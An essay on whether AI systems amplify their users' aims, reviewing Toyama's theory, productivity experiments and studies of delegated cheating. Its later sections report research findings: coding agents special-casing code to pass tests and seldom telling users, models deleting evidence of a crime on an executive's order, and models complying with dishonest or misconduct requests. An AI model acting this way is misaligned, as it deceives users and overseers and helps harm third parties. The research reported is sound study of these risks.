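# Whether AI systems amplify their users' aims and attention, and who is responsible for the results

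## What it means for a technology to amplify its users

On the amplification view of artificial intelligence, an AI system increases the effect of whatever its users bring to it, good or bad, and supplies no direction of its own. The idea is common in the technology business. According to the Free Press Journal's *Get Beyond The Arguments Of Slop vs Sophistication*, Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, has called AI systems "cognitive amplifier tools" and holds that how people choose to apply a model matters more than the model's power. DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals for the *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* and concluded that AI magnifies the strengths of high-performing organisations and the dysfunctions of struggling ones.

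People who describe a technology as an amplifier often conclude that users are responsible for the results because users supply the direction. That conclusion depends on the description being accurate. If a system also changes what people want, or selects which of their wants to act on, then some of the direction comes from elsewhere, and the people who built or deployed the system may bear more responsibility.

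### The systems and the people behind them

The claim covers two different kinds of software. A recommender system chooses and orders what each person sees, as in a social media feed. An AI assistant, or chatbot, is a language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text) that answers a user's requests in conversation. Some assistants also work as AI agents, which use tools or accounts to carry out a task in several steps on the user's behalf. An agent can book a flight as well as find one. Businesses adopted agents quickly. Zewe (2026), in *Q&A*, cites a November 2025 report in which 35 percent of surveyed businesses had deployed them and another 44 percent planned to do so soon.

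The developer builds the AI model or the ranking system, and EU law calls it the "provider". The deployer puts the system to use in a product, service or workplace, and the user directs it or reads what it shows. Developer and deployer are often different companies. Phillip Isola, a computer scientist at MIT, told Zewe that most companies offering agents rely on the same few models and put their own wrappers around them. When a passenger argues with an airline's chatbot about a refund, for example, an AI laboratory may be the developer, while the airline is the deployer and the passenger is the user. The airline's wishes about refunds may shape the answers as much as the passenger's do. With a social media feed, one company is usually both developer and deployer, and the user gives hardly any explicit instructions, so the system works mostly from what the user clicks on and watches.

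### Toyama's theory

The best-developed version of the amplification view comes from Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist who helped start Microsoft's research lab in India. He spent more than five years there, working on over 50 projects that tried to help poorer communities with digital technology. He told Hindi (2026), in *Are we doomed by AI?*, that the vast majority succeeded as research but had no effect in the world. The obstacles were human: people without education or training, dysfunctional or corrupt organisations, and leaders who did not care about their constituents.

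In 2011 Toyama, in *Technology as Amplifier in International Development*, turned this experience into a theory that technology multiplies people's capacity in the direction of their intent. On this theory, a computer does good only in proportion to the competence and good will already present, and it cannot substitute for either. On an additive theory, by contrast, a computer does a certain amount of good wherever someone installs it, so giving computers to the poor should help close the gap between them and the rich.

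Toyama's main case is the telecentre, a kind of Internet café that governments, charities and firms set up in poor communities to speed development. Hopes were high, and one south Indian telecentre reported saving a farmer more than $100 by putting him on a video call with an agricultural expert in time to rescue his okra. But most telecentres could not cover their running costs, which were over $100 a month in a typical rural area, and many closed within months or a few years. The small minority that did well almost always had a devoted non-profit or a talented entrepreneur behind them. This fits his theory, but supports it less strongly than it might seem. Toyama describes the research on telecentres as limited in rigour and scale, and the same pattern would appear if the computers did very little and capable people did the rest.

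Toyama expects technology to widen inequality, because people differ in access, in capacity and in motivation.

Access depends partly on who can afford to buy, run, repair and replace the machines. It also depends on whom the producers build for. Most producers are companies that want a profit, so they build for customers who can pay. Africa has more than 2,000 languages by the estimate Toyama gives, yet almost all the software in use there was in European languages. He adds briefly that technology also amplifies its producers' intent. This matters a good deal for responsibility because it means that, even in the original theory, technology carries the aims of people other than its users.

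To illustrate differences in capacity, Toyama imagines giving a university researcher and a very poor farmer from a remote village the same Internet-connected PC, and asking each to raise as much money as possible for charity in 24 hours. The researcher would raise far more because of their education, social ties, self-confidence and organisational skill. Since the PCs are identical, the difference in results must come from the people using them.

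Motivation is what people want to do with the technology. When a village got a PC, the main users were young men who played games, watched films and looked at adult content, and they often passed over the language lessons and accounting tutors that might have raised their incomes. Toyama refuses to moralise about this, since well-paid office workers do not spend their evenings on career advice either. He also argues that upbringing and circumstance shape motivation, and that any blame for people's failure to benefit falls on history, social structures and the world's failure to invest in education. The popular version of his argument instead treats whatever the machine produces as the user's own doing.

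### Where the idea came from

Toyama took the core of the theory from Philip Agre, who studied the Internet's role in politics. In *Real-Time Politics*, Agre (2002) argued that the Internet "changes nothing on its own" but can strengthen forces already at work, and that these stronger forces may then bring about change. By "forces" he meant the combined effect of the activities that institutions such as parties, legislatures and newspapers organise. He contrasted this "amplification model" with a "reinforcement model", which predicts that new technology will leave the existing distribution of power in place. Agre left open whether the distribution of power would change, because the Internet amplifies some forces more than others and many of them conflict.

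Agre's example is American elections. Cheaper research on public opinion helps rival candidates compete for the same voters in the middle, which makes elections closer. It also helps a party that controls the drawing of electoral districts to draw safe ones, which makes elections less competitive. The technology amplifies both tendencies, but Agre thought the second outweighs the first in most Congressional districts. We therefore can't tell much about the result of amplification until we know which forces a technology amplifies and by how much. Agre was also writing about institutions, and applying his model to the responsibility of an individual user requires a further argument that the model does not supply.

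Toyama's second source was Mark Warschauer's research on schools, which found that computers improved education in well-run schools with strong teachers but had no effect or a negative one in schools struggling with the basics. The negative results don't quite fit the idea of technology as a pure multiplier, which can make a small benefit larger but cannot turn it into a harm. *Kentaro Toyama Responds* quotes Warschauer's explanation that a push for equipment can draw attention away from other things the school needs. This displacement is a separate effect, in addition to any amplification.

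The oldest of the three influences is the "knowledge gap hypothesis", which Phillip Tichenor and colleagues proposed in 1970. They found that better-off groups learned the most from the mass media, partly because educated people take in new facts more easily and look for them more often. A public information campaign can therefore teach everyone something and still leave less educated people further behind.

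### The multiplier in numbers

Suppose two people have capacities of 2 and 10, measured in units of useful results. One tool multiplies each person's capacity by 3, and another adds 5 to it. These figures are invented. The last two rows add a person with no capacity and a person with a capacity of 10 whose aim is harmful, shown by a minus sign.

| | Without a tool | Tool that multiplies by 3 | Tool that adds 5 |
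|---|---|---|---|
| Less capable user | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| More capable user | 10 | 30 | 15 |
| Gap between them | 8 | 24 | 8 |
| User with no capacity | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Capable user with a harmful aim | −10 | −30 | −5 |

A tool that triples each user's results turns 10 and 2 into 30 and 6, widening the gap between the two users from 8 to 24. A tool that adds the same amount to each result leaves the gap at 8. Tripling keeps the ratio at five to one, so the more capable user does not pull ahead proportionately unless another factor is involved, such as unequal access. If only the more capable user gets the tool, the results are 30 and 2, a ratio of fifteen to one.

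The last row shows why amplification alone does not settle who is responsible for harm. The user's aim made the result negative, but 20 of the 30 units of damage would not have happened without the tool. Toyama makes a similar point about guns. People who say that "people kill people" are right that violence needs human intent, and their opponents are right that guns magnify hurtful intent that would otherwise have done less harm. Whether a tool that only magnifies intent is morally neutral is a separate dispute. Pope Leo XIV writes in *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) that technology is "never neutral".

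### Fung's objection

In 2010 Boston Review published an essay by Toyama along these lines, with replies from critics. Archon Fung's reply granted that technology amplifies people's motives and capabilities, but denied that anyone can understand these apart from particular technologies. His three-year-old son could easily find and play a favourite game on an iPhone, and Fung argued that this ability depended on the phone's design. He argued that aims aren't fixed either, since users may not know what a technology is good for until they use it. Fung also argued that makers' intentions matter as well as users', and that engineers could deliberately build tools that are especially valuable to the least advantaged.

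Toyama replied that powerful technologies serve many purposes, and that rich, skilled and well-connected people will inevitably make better use of them. This is a fair answer on inequality, but it does little to address aims that form while people use a technology. Toyama called it wishful thinking to expect technology to create intent, but he was discussing good intent, such as better financial habits among people who use a mobile payment service. A technology might be poor at encouraging thrift and still be quite good at creating other wants.

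### The theory applied to AI

Toyama has since named his theory the "Law of Amplification" and extended it to AI. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Toyama* (2023) gives his examples. ChatGPT helps honest writers brainstorm and bad students cheat, and face recognition helps responsible police departments catch suspects while it misleads sloppy officials into arresting innocent people. The word "misleads" implies that the technology does more than amplify, since a false match adds an error that the officials did not bring with them. Toyama argues from the law that people should change the underlying human forces through law, culture and social norms instead of looking to technology for a fix.

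In 2026 he still holds the view, with a qualification. The announcement of an October lecture, the University of Michigan's *GenAI and Education* (2026), says that technology amplifies human forces "for the most part". In the interview with Hindi, he said it is not good that ChatGPT can write the first draft of things we ought to write ourselves, because we lose something by not doing it. This worry fits awkwardly with the law. If he is right, the tool wears away the capacity it is supposed to multiply, and the 10 in the table falls.

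### Three ways the multiplier can fail

Substitution occurs when the tool supplies ability that the user lacks. If a system performs at level 9 for everyone, a user with a capacity of 2 now gets 9, a user with 10 gains little or nothing, and the gap shrinks from 8 to about 1. Dean Karlan, another contributor to the Boston Review forum, thought that some older technologies already came close to this, because services that spread price information seemed to improve markets without any motivated organisation behind them. Toyama remains doubtful about AI. *Can artificial intelligence reduce wage inequality?* (Hindi, 2026) reports that he called the assumptions of a Stanford study "rickety" after it modelled AI as narrowing wage inequality, partly by simplifying tasks so that less skilled people could do them. Settling the matter requires measuring how much weaker and stronger workers gain, which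 a model cannot do. Substitution also changes the risk of misuse. A would-be attacker with no skill is harmless if the tool only multiplies ability, because three times zero is zero, but may be dangerous if the tool supplies the skill.

Redirection occurs when the system itself changes the user's aim or belief. For example, someone undecided about a ballot measure might form a firm opinion because of how a chatbot presented the case. Amplification can't create or reverse an aim because it only strengthens one that already exists. The border between the two is blurred, since a person whose faint suspicion grows into a conviction has had an existing impulse strengthened and also believes something new.

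Selection is the system's choice of which of a user's conflicting wishes to serve. Suppose that late in the evening a person's wish to sleep has a strength of 6 and their wish to keep watching videos has a strength of 4. Left alone, the person goes to bed. If a feed triples only the wish to watch, that wish rises to 12 and the person stays up. In a sense the feed only amplified a wish the user already had, but its ranking system changed the outcome. Agre's warning that technology does not amplify all forces equally also applies to the competing wishes of one person.

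Applying these tests to assistants and feeds requires a different kind of measurement for each. Researchers can detect substitution by comparing gains among weak and strong users, and redirection by recording users' aims and beliefs before and after use. To test for selection, they have to ask people what they would have wanted on reflection. Counting users is not enough for any of these tests. As Karlan pointed out in the Boston Review, a new way of smoking tobacco could spread widely without doing anybody any good.

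Much of the best evidence comes from randomised experiments, in which researchers choose at random who gets a tool. The groups start out alike on average, so if they later differ by more than chance would explain, the difference is the effect of the tool, at least for those people over that period. The economist Leigh Linden ran such trials with PCs in Indian and Colombian schools. By Toyama's account, the PCs helped pupils when they supplemented teaching but hurt them when they replaced the teacher. Researchers often express the size of an effect in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people usually differ on the measure. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations lifts a person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th, and an effect of 1 lifts them to about the 84th.

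## How AI assistants multiply ability, and for whom

If an AI assistant multiplies what its user can already do, the most able users should gain the most from it. Companies that run assistants can look for this pattern in records of millions of conversations. These records cover fairly recent models, but they don't show what the same people would have achieved without the assistant. Experimenters can measure this by withholding the assistant from some people, but only for one task at a time, and the model is often out of date by the time the results appear. The company records mostly fit the idea that abler users gain more, but most of the experiments don't.

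### Prompts and replies

For the January 2026 edition of its regular study of how people use its assistant Claude, the Economic Index, Anthropic sampled a million conversations from one week in November 2025 (*Economic primitives*, Anthropic, 2026). Claude estimated how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand the user's prompts, and how many to understand the replies. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across US states (1 is a perfect straight-line relationship). Anthropic concluded that Claude can respond in a sophisticated way but tends to do so only when users write sophisticated prompts.

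Amplification would produce this pattern, but so would differences in topic. A question about contract law needs harder words than one about pasta, and so does its answer, whoever is asking. Reading level is also a poor measure of usefulness, since the best reply to a difficult question may be simple.

A correlation also can't show whether a tool multiplies users' ability or adds the same amount to everyone's. If Claude answered everybody at one year of schooling above their prompt, the correlation would be 1, but the gap between users would stay the same. In the June 2026 edition of the index, Anthropic reported a similar pattern, with a correlation of 0.87 across conversations and replies about one year above prompts on average. The difference was 2.6 years when people asked for images and graphics and about zero for academic papers. Some of this difference may only reflect that people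 type tersely and Claude writes polished prose.

The matching also depends on the developer. As Anthropic points out, a company could instruct its model always to write for a middle-school reader. The correlation would then collapse even if the users didn't change.

Another result in the January edition seems to favour the educated. By Claude's own estimates, it sped up tasks whose prompts needed 12 years of schooling ninefold, and those needing 16 years twelvefold. Success was slightly lower on college-level tasks (66 percent, against 70 percent for tasks below high-school level), but the harder tasks still showed the larger speedup after Anthropic allowed for failures. However, these figures compare tasks rather than people, so a professor's request for a recipe counts at the low end.

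### Experience with the tool

*Learning curves* (Anthropic, March 2026) compared Claude users who had signed up at least six months earlier with all other users. Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded. The headline finding was a 10 percent higher success rate for the longer-standing users. In the regressions, their advantage was about 5 percentage points before adjustment, about 3 when comparing people doing the same narrowly defined task, and about 4 after further adjustments for factors such as the model, type of use and country.

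Anthropic thinks users may be learning by doing, but it acknowledges that selection could also explain the gap. Early adopters may have been more technical from the start, and people who got poor results may have left. Suppose half of all new users succeed 60 percent of the time and the other half 70 percent, for an average of 65. If everyone in the weaker half quits within six months, the average rises to 70 even though nobody has learned anything. Anthropic's controls don't rule this out, because it didn't compare the same person's first month with their seventh. Experience is a plausible but unproven reason that experienced users do somewhat better.

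### Experiments in which weaker workers gained most

In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues summarise the best-known productivity studies. Four of these stand out for their size or influence.

| People studied | Average effect of the assistant | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|
| 444 college-educated professionals | Quality up 0.45 standard deviations, time down 0.83 | Those who did worse without it |
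| 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group | 12.2% more tasks, done 25.1% faster | Weaker consultants (about 43%, against 17% for the top half) |
| 5,172 customer-support agents | 15% more issues resolved per hour | Novice or less skilled agents (30–34%) |
| 4,867 software developers | 26% more tasks completed | Less experienced developers |

These studies tested early assistants, so the sizes of the effects are out of date. The direction is still informative, because an assistant that only multiplied ability would have produced the opposite. But the people in each study had broadly similar jobs or similar schooling, so the results leave out much of the difference in ability that the theory is about.

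Cruces and colleagues designed their own experiment to include it. In late 2025 they recruited 1,174 Argentine adults, some with little or no education after high school and others who had completed more than half of a degree. Everyone received an email from an imaginary boss, studied several sources of information, and wrote a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant built on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025.

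Without the assistant, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. With it, the more educated gained 0.834 and the less educated gained 1.242, so the gap fell to 0.139. Less educated people with the assistant scored well above more educated people without it. On this task, access to the tool mattered more than schooling. That makes Toyama's point about unequal access more pressing, even though his prediction about capacity failed.

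More educated people still had some advantage. They wrote more detailed prompts and organised the work somewhat better. In a follow-up without the assistant, the less educated people who had used it did a little better than those who had not, but they still trailed their more educated counterparts by 0.2 standard deviations.

### Experiments in which the strong pulled ahead

The clearest case on the other side comes from Kenya. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) studied 640 owners of small businesses such as poultry farms and fast-food joints. They gave a random half access to a WhatsApp business mentor powered by GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and gave the other half a standard business guide. They surveyed everyone about revenue and profit three times beforehand and four times afterwards.

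The average effect was close to zero, but owners who had been below the median did 0.09 standard deviations worse with the mentor, a drop of nearly 10 percent in revenue or profit. Owners above the median did 0.19 standard deviations better, a gain of about 15 percent. The evidence for the loss is stronger, since the range of plausible values for the gain (−0.02 to 0.38) just includes zero. The evidence for a difference between the two groups is also fairly strong.

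In that 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues thought the weaker owners had done worse because they asked about harder problems, an explanation they later dropped. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice but acted on different parts of it. The researchers give examples in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*. Everyone received both generic suggestions, such as lowering prices or advertising more, and ideas suited to their business. Weaker owners were more likely to cut prices and spend more on advertising, which often reduced their margins. Among the stronger owners, one started renting out gaming accessories at a cybercafe, and another began selling cold sodas to customers waiting at a car wash.

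A simple multiplier can't explain the losses, just as it can't explain those at the struggling schools in Warschauer's research. The mentor gave the owners new options, some of them bad, and whether these helped or hurt depended on the owners' judgement.

How much people gain from an AI assistant may depend on their skill at using it rather than on the abilities schools measure. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) had people study a technical subject on their own, randomly assigning them either traditional materials or a language model. The model helped on average. Skill at drawing out, filtering and verifying the model's answers predicted who benefited, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People who lacked that skill gained little or did worse. Giving participants conceptual maps reduced the spread in results, so a better-designed workflow can make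 up for some of the skill a user lacks.

### What decides between the two patterns

Bigoni, Ichino and colleagues (2025), in *Equalizer or amplifier?*, compare AI to physical tools. A crane lets a weak person lift nearly as much as a strong one, whereas a strong person can do more with a hammer than a weak one can. They think most early studies suggest that AI works like the crane, but they call the evidence inconclusive.

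One proposed explanation is the difficulty of the task. An (2025), in *AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?*, argues that on routine work, AI lifts everyone towards a competent standard that experts already meet. On work that needs judgement, experts can direct and correct the model, while novices can't tell a good answer from a plausible mistake. An's own evidence is informal observation of some 10 to 20 colleagues at one software company, and he acknowledges that hardly any experiments have tested both patterns together.

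Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because the Argentine task wasn't routine. Participants had to work out what had gone wrong in a business, which seems much like what the Kenyan owners were doing. But the Argentine participants had all the relevant information in front of them and could paste it into the assistant, while the Kenyan mentor had only what the owner thought to mention.

The Argentine assistant could also do most of the task itself, since the task was to write something, while the mentor in Kenya could only advise. Otis and colleagues point out that nobody can copy and paste business advice, and that an owner may lack the skill or money to carry it out.

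It also matters who judges the output. In Argentina the researchers marked the replies, so a participant could score well by submitting a good draft without fully understanding it. In Kenya the owner had to judge the advice before acting on it, and customers later determined whether it worked. According to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), Peter McCrory, a co-author of the Economic Index, says that Claude can assemble an overview of research in minutes, but that the overview's value depends on the user's expertise in evaluating it.

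Users seem to check less when the output looks finished. *The AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) examined 9,830 conversations and found that when Claude produced something like a document or an app, users were 5.2 percentage points less likely to point out missing context and 3.7 points less likely to check facts. They may have been testing the result elsewhere, which Anthropic could not see.

Bigoni and colleagues also predict that tight deadlines will favour able users, while longer deadlines will let weaker users catch up, because asking good questions and verifying answers takes time.

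### The same tool on two tasks

Suppose a novice and an expert run similar shops. Each has to answer a standard complaint, which is routine, and decide how to respond to a new competitor, which is harder. Without help, the novice's work on either task is worth 3 units and the expert's is worth 8 (these figures are invented).

On the complaint, the assistant writes a letter worth 7. The novice sends it, and the expert keeps their own better version. On the competitor, the assistant makes two suggestions. One suits the shop and adds 2 units, and the other is generic and subtracts 4. The expert picks the right one. The novice can't tell them apart, so they in effect choose at random and lose 1 unit on average.

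| | Novice | Expert | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either task, no assistant | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Complaint, with the assistant | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Competitor, with the assistant | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Competitor, if the assistant makes only the good suggestion | 5 | 10 | 5 |

The assistant shrinks the gap from 5 to 1 on the first task and widens it to 8 on the second. The last row shows a hypothetical better assistant that leaves out the bad suggestion. With it, the novice gains as much as the expert, although neither has become more skilled. The advantage a user gets from good judgement therefore depends partly on how much bad advice the tool's developer lets through. For the same reason, the Kenyan result, which came from a 2023 model, may not hold for current models.

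### Agents that finish the work themselves

An agent that completes a long task alone should further weaken the idea that AI multiplies the user's own ability, because the user does less of the work. The best evidence is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. It counts a session as a verified success if Claude judges that the user got what they wanted and there is hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. Among sessions that produced code, 34 percent of those by people in software jobs met this standard, compared with 29 percent of everyone else's. A professional coding background, once necessary for this work, now makes little difference.

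Knowing the subject still matters. An accountant who has never written Python but knows exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce counts as an expert here. Sessions with novices reached verified success 15 percent of the time, against 28 to 33 percent for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it 19 percent of the time and others 5 to 7 percent. So the agent can substitute for coding skill, but users still benefit from knowing the subject, and a working grasp of it is enough to get most of that benefit. However, Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, so a user whose session goes smoothly may look more expert than they are.

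Agents also complicate the multiplier picture by making some of the planning decisions. Users made about 70 percent of these decisions, meaning what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished. Claude made the other 30 percent, along with about 80 percent of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. An agent that decides what counts as finished supplies part of the aim, so a theory in which all the direction comes from the user is incomplete.

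The user's judgement matters least where a machine can check the result. Anthropic reported that in 2026 Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A program did the kind of checking that the Kenyan owners had to do themselves, though somebody still had to make sure that the formal statement matched the theorem.

Most office work has no such checker, so human attention becomes the limit. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Hiring managers had started to give more weight to autonomy and judgement and less to technical expertise. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An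 army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, reports from the same study that the junior share of technical hires fell from 27 to 9 percent.

This is one fast-growing company that sells the tool, and its hiring may have changed for other reasons. But if other employers do the same, AI could narrow the gap between junior and senior workers on a given task while widening it in the labour market, because employers would hire fewer of the people who would gain most from the tool.

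## What happens when the user's aim is dishonest or harmful

The people in the productivity studies had ordinary aims, such as answering customers or running a shop. If AI only amplifies its users' aims, it should help a dishonest user cheat more effectively and leave an honest user honest. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested both expectations in 13 experiments. Machines did carry out dishonest instructions more readily than human helpers did. But many people who would probably have been honest on their own cheated when a machine did the reporting, and how many did so depended on how they had to instruct it.

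### Three ways to tell a machine to cheat

In the basic task, participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported each result. For each roll, they earned the number of cents they reported, from one to six, whatever the die had shown. Honest reports earned 35 cents in total and ten sixes earned 60, so the most a participant could gain by cheating was 25 cents. The stakes are tiny, but earlier research found that behaviour in this task predicts fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices.

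The researchers randomly assigned 597 people in the United States to report the rolls themselves or to pass the job to a simple program in one of three ways. One group wrote rules for which number the program should report for each possible roll. Another chose whether the program would learn from data showing an honest player, an occasional cheat or someone who always reported a six. A third group set a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

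| Who reported, and how | What cheating required | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reporting a false number | About 95% |
| A program following written rules | Stating which false number to report | About 75% |
| A program trained on chosen data | Choosing a dishonest player's data | About 50% |
| A program given a goal | Turning the dial away from accuracy | About 15% |

A second experiment gave 801 people the same task but let those with a program choose whether to use it. About half did, and their honesty rates were very similar to those in the first experiment.

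The figure for the dial needs some care because only the "maximize accuracy" position counted as honest, and moving the dial a single notch counted as partial cheating. If people had set it at random, one in seven (14 percent) would have looked honest, which is almost exactly what happened. But random choice would also have put only one in seven at the profit end, and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that between a third and a half cheated to the fullest extent. The main results also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories.

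### Why vague instructions invite cheating

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by the discomfort of seeing yourself as dishonest or having others see you that way. To cheat by writing rules, a person has to spell out the lie, for example by telling the program to report a 6 whenever the die shows a 1. With the dial, they can ask for profit and leave the misreporting to the program. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, Zoe Rahwan compares the two methods to shoplifting in person and sending a drone into the shop to fetch the item.

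Suppose a person would give up 40 cents to avoid writing down a lie, but only 15 cents to avoid turning a dial towards profit (these two figures are invented). Cheating fully earns them 25 cents, so they will write honest rules but set the dial to profit. Their choices differ because of the interface, since they value money equally in both cases.

The dial's effect is closer to selection than to simple amplification, because it did more than make dishonest people more effective. Participants wanted the money and also wanted to think of themselves as honest, and the interface affected which of these wishes they acted on. They still set the dial themselves, but the designer of the controls can raise or lower the amount of cheating without changing anything about the users.

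Vagueness can't be the only cause, because honesty also fell from 95 to 75 percent when people used written rules, which are completely explicit. The researchers had not expected this drop. Having something else make the false report may itself create some moral distance. The evidence for this is indirect, since the researchers found no clear pattern when they asked participants about their moral emotions.

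Outside the laboratory, people often give software a goal and leave the method open. Köbis and colleagues mention a ride-sharing algorithm, set to maximise profit, that urged drivers to relocate to create artificial surge pricing. The people who set such a goal may not have wanted any cheating.

*Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a more systematic experiment, in which 44 model versions worked as coding agents on tasks with a conflict in the tests. The agents cheated in 64 percent of 2,640 episodes, nearly always by writing a special case into the code. Rates varied widely, even among recent models. GPT-6 Sol cheated in 57 percent of its episodes, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which came out in the same month, never did. Users may not notice the cheating. In a similar experiment, *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), three models cheated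 264 times and clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 27 percent of those episodes. So a bare goal can lead to dishonesty that the user neither requested nor knows about, depending on which developer's model they use.

### Who carries out a dishonest instruction

Köbis and colleagues then asked 390 people to write instructions for the die-roll task in ordinary words, one set for a human and one for a language-model chatbot. People asked for some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, roughly the same share as with written rules. The researchers found no good evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans.

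In a tax task, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to report their income, which was taxed at 35 percent, with the tax going to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted machines to declare 82.9 percent of the income and humans to declare 85.0 percent. When people have to put a request into words, it seems to matter little whether a human or a machine will read it.

Human helpers carried out dishonest requests much less often than GPT-4 did, even though they could earn a bonus for doing what the instruction's writer wanted. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, humans obeyed 42 percent of the fully dishonest instructions in the die-roll task, while GPT-4 obeyed 93 percent. In the tax task, humans obeyed 26 percent and GPT-4 obeyed 61 percent.

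In the die-roll experiment, 55 of the 390 participants, or about 14 in 100, asked the chatbot to cheat fully. At the rates above, human helpers would carry out about 6 of those 14 requests and GPT-4 about 13. The same requests would therefore lead to about twice as much cheating with GPT-4, because it removes a check that reluctant humans provide. Köbis and colleagues add that machines make delegation easier and therefore more frequent, which would increase the total amount of cheating even if people were no more inclined to cheat.

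The researchers also tested whether warnings would stop the models from obeying dishonest instructions. They used a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a flat ban on misreporting. They placed each warning either in the system prompt, which holds a deployer's standing instructions to the model, or at the end of the user's message. Without any warning, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98 percent of the fully dishonest instructions, and Llama 3.3 obeyed 79 percent. Every warning worked well on GPT-4. For the other three models, obedience remained the most common response unless the flat ban appeared at the end of the user's message. That remedy is awkward because a deployer would have to write a separate ban for each kind of cheating and add it to the user's message.

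### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated these experiments on late-2026 models. Related tests suggest that the results would now depend heavily on the model and the request.

In *I must delete the evidence* (January 2026), Rivasseau told 16 models to monitor staff messages at a fictional bank and obey its chief executive. The messages showed that an employee had found evidence of fraud, confronted the executive, and was now trapped and bleeding in the basement. The executive then asked the model to delete the employee's messages. Twelve of the models obeyed in at least half of their ten runs. The other four never did, and GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee in every run.

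A model that helps with petty dishonesty may still refuse to help cover up violence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed almost every instruction to cheat at dice but refused all ten times in this scenario. One scenario can't establish how often models would assist crime in general.

AI models can also recognise that a request is wrong and still help with it. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do* (Meguimtsop and Acuna, 2026) tested eight models with requests for help with offences such as fabrication and plagiarism. When asked whether the most covert requests involved misconduct, the models correctly identified it 91 percent of the time, but they refused only about a third of the same requests when told to carry them out. Claude Sonnet 4.6 helped with 5.9 percent of all the requests it had identified as misconduct, and GPT-4o helped with 72.5 percent of those it had identified.

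Rewriting an instruction as a question about whether the act was acceptable raised refusals from 52 to 88 percent. Part of this increase may be trivial, because a model can answer such a question by saying no. Still, as in the human results, cheating became less common once the instruction openly raised the moral question.

The strongest models now do much better when the misconduct is obvious. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports that leading models pass at least 93 percent of tests that check whether they resist unsafe pressure from a teammate and report misconduct. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, resist the pressure in 75 percent of tests. Most of the remaining failures occur when breaking a rule looks harmless. Three times, Claude Opus approved a teammate's decision to switch off a faulty software test, although its instructions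 forbade changing the tests. It refused in every case where switching off a check could hurt someone.

### Measuring how much the help matters

For crimes that require rare skills, such as a serious cyberattack, an obedient assistant may still make little difference. Researchers call the difference it makes uplift: how much better someone does at a task with AI help than they would have done without it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, express a user's ability with AI help as:

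C(user with AI) = f(C(user), C(AI), X)

C(user) is what the person can do alone, C(AI) is what the system can do, and X is their outside access, such as tools. The formula is only a schema that leaves open how the three combine, so it covers both multiplication and substitution, and it allows for help that makes the user worse.

Uplift is the gap between what a user can do with AI and what the same user can do alone, so its size depends on what "alone" means. In the invented example below, the share of novices who succeed at a task with a new assistant stays at 12 percent, and only the comparison group changes.

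| What the comparison group has | Success in that group | Success with the new assistant | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside help | 1% | 12% | 11 points, or 12 times |
| The internet | 8% | 12% | 4 points, or 1.5 times |
| The internet and last year's assistant | 11% | 12% | 1 point, or 1.1 times |

All three numbers are correct answers to different questions. The first might matter to a historian of technology. A developer deciding whether to release the new model needs the third, as long as last year's model is available to the people the developer is worried about. A ratio can make a rare event sound common, since an increase from 1 in 10,000 to 12 in 10,000 is also twelvefold.

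Success rates leave out the number of people who try. If 1,000 people attempt a crime and 1 percent succeed, there are 10 successful crimes. If an assistant leaves the success rate at 1 percent but encourages another 1,000 people to try, there are 20. Trials that recruit people to attempt a task can't measure how many more people an assistant would encourage to try.

### Trials with novices in biology

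The largest public laboratory trial found that access to AI had little effect on whether novices completed the core tasks. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model the making of a virus. Everyone could use the internet, and a random half could also use leading AI models from the summer of 2025, without the usual safety classifiers. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

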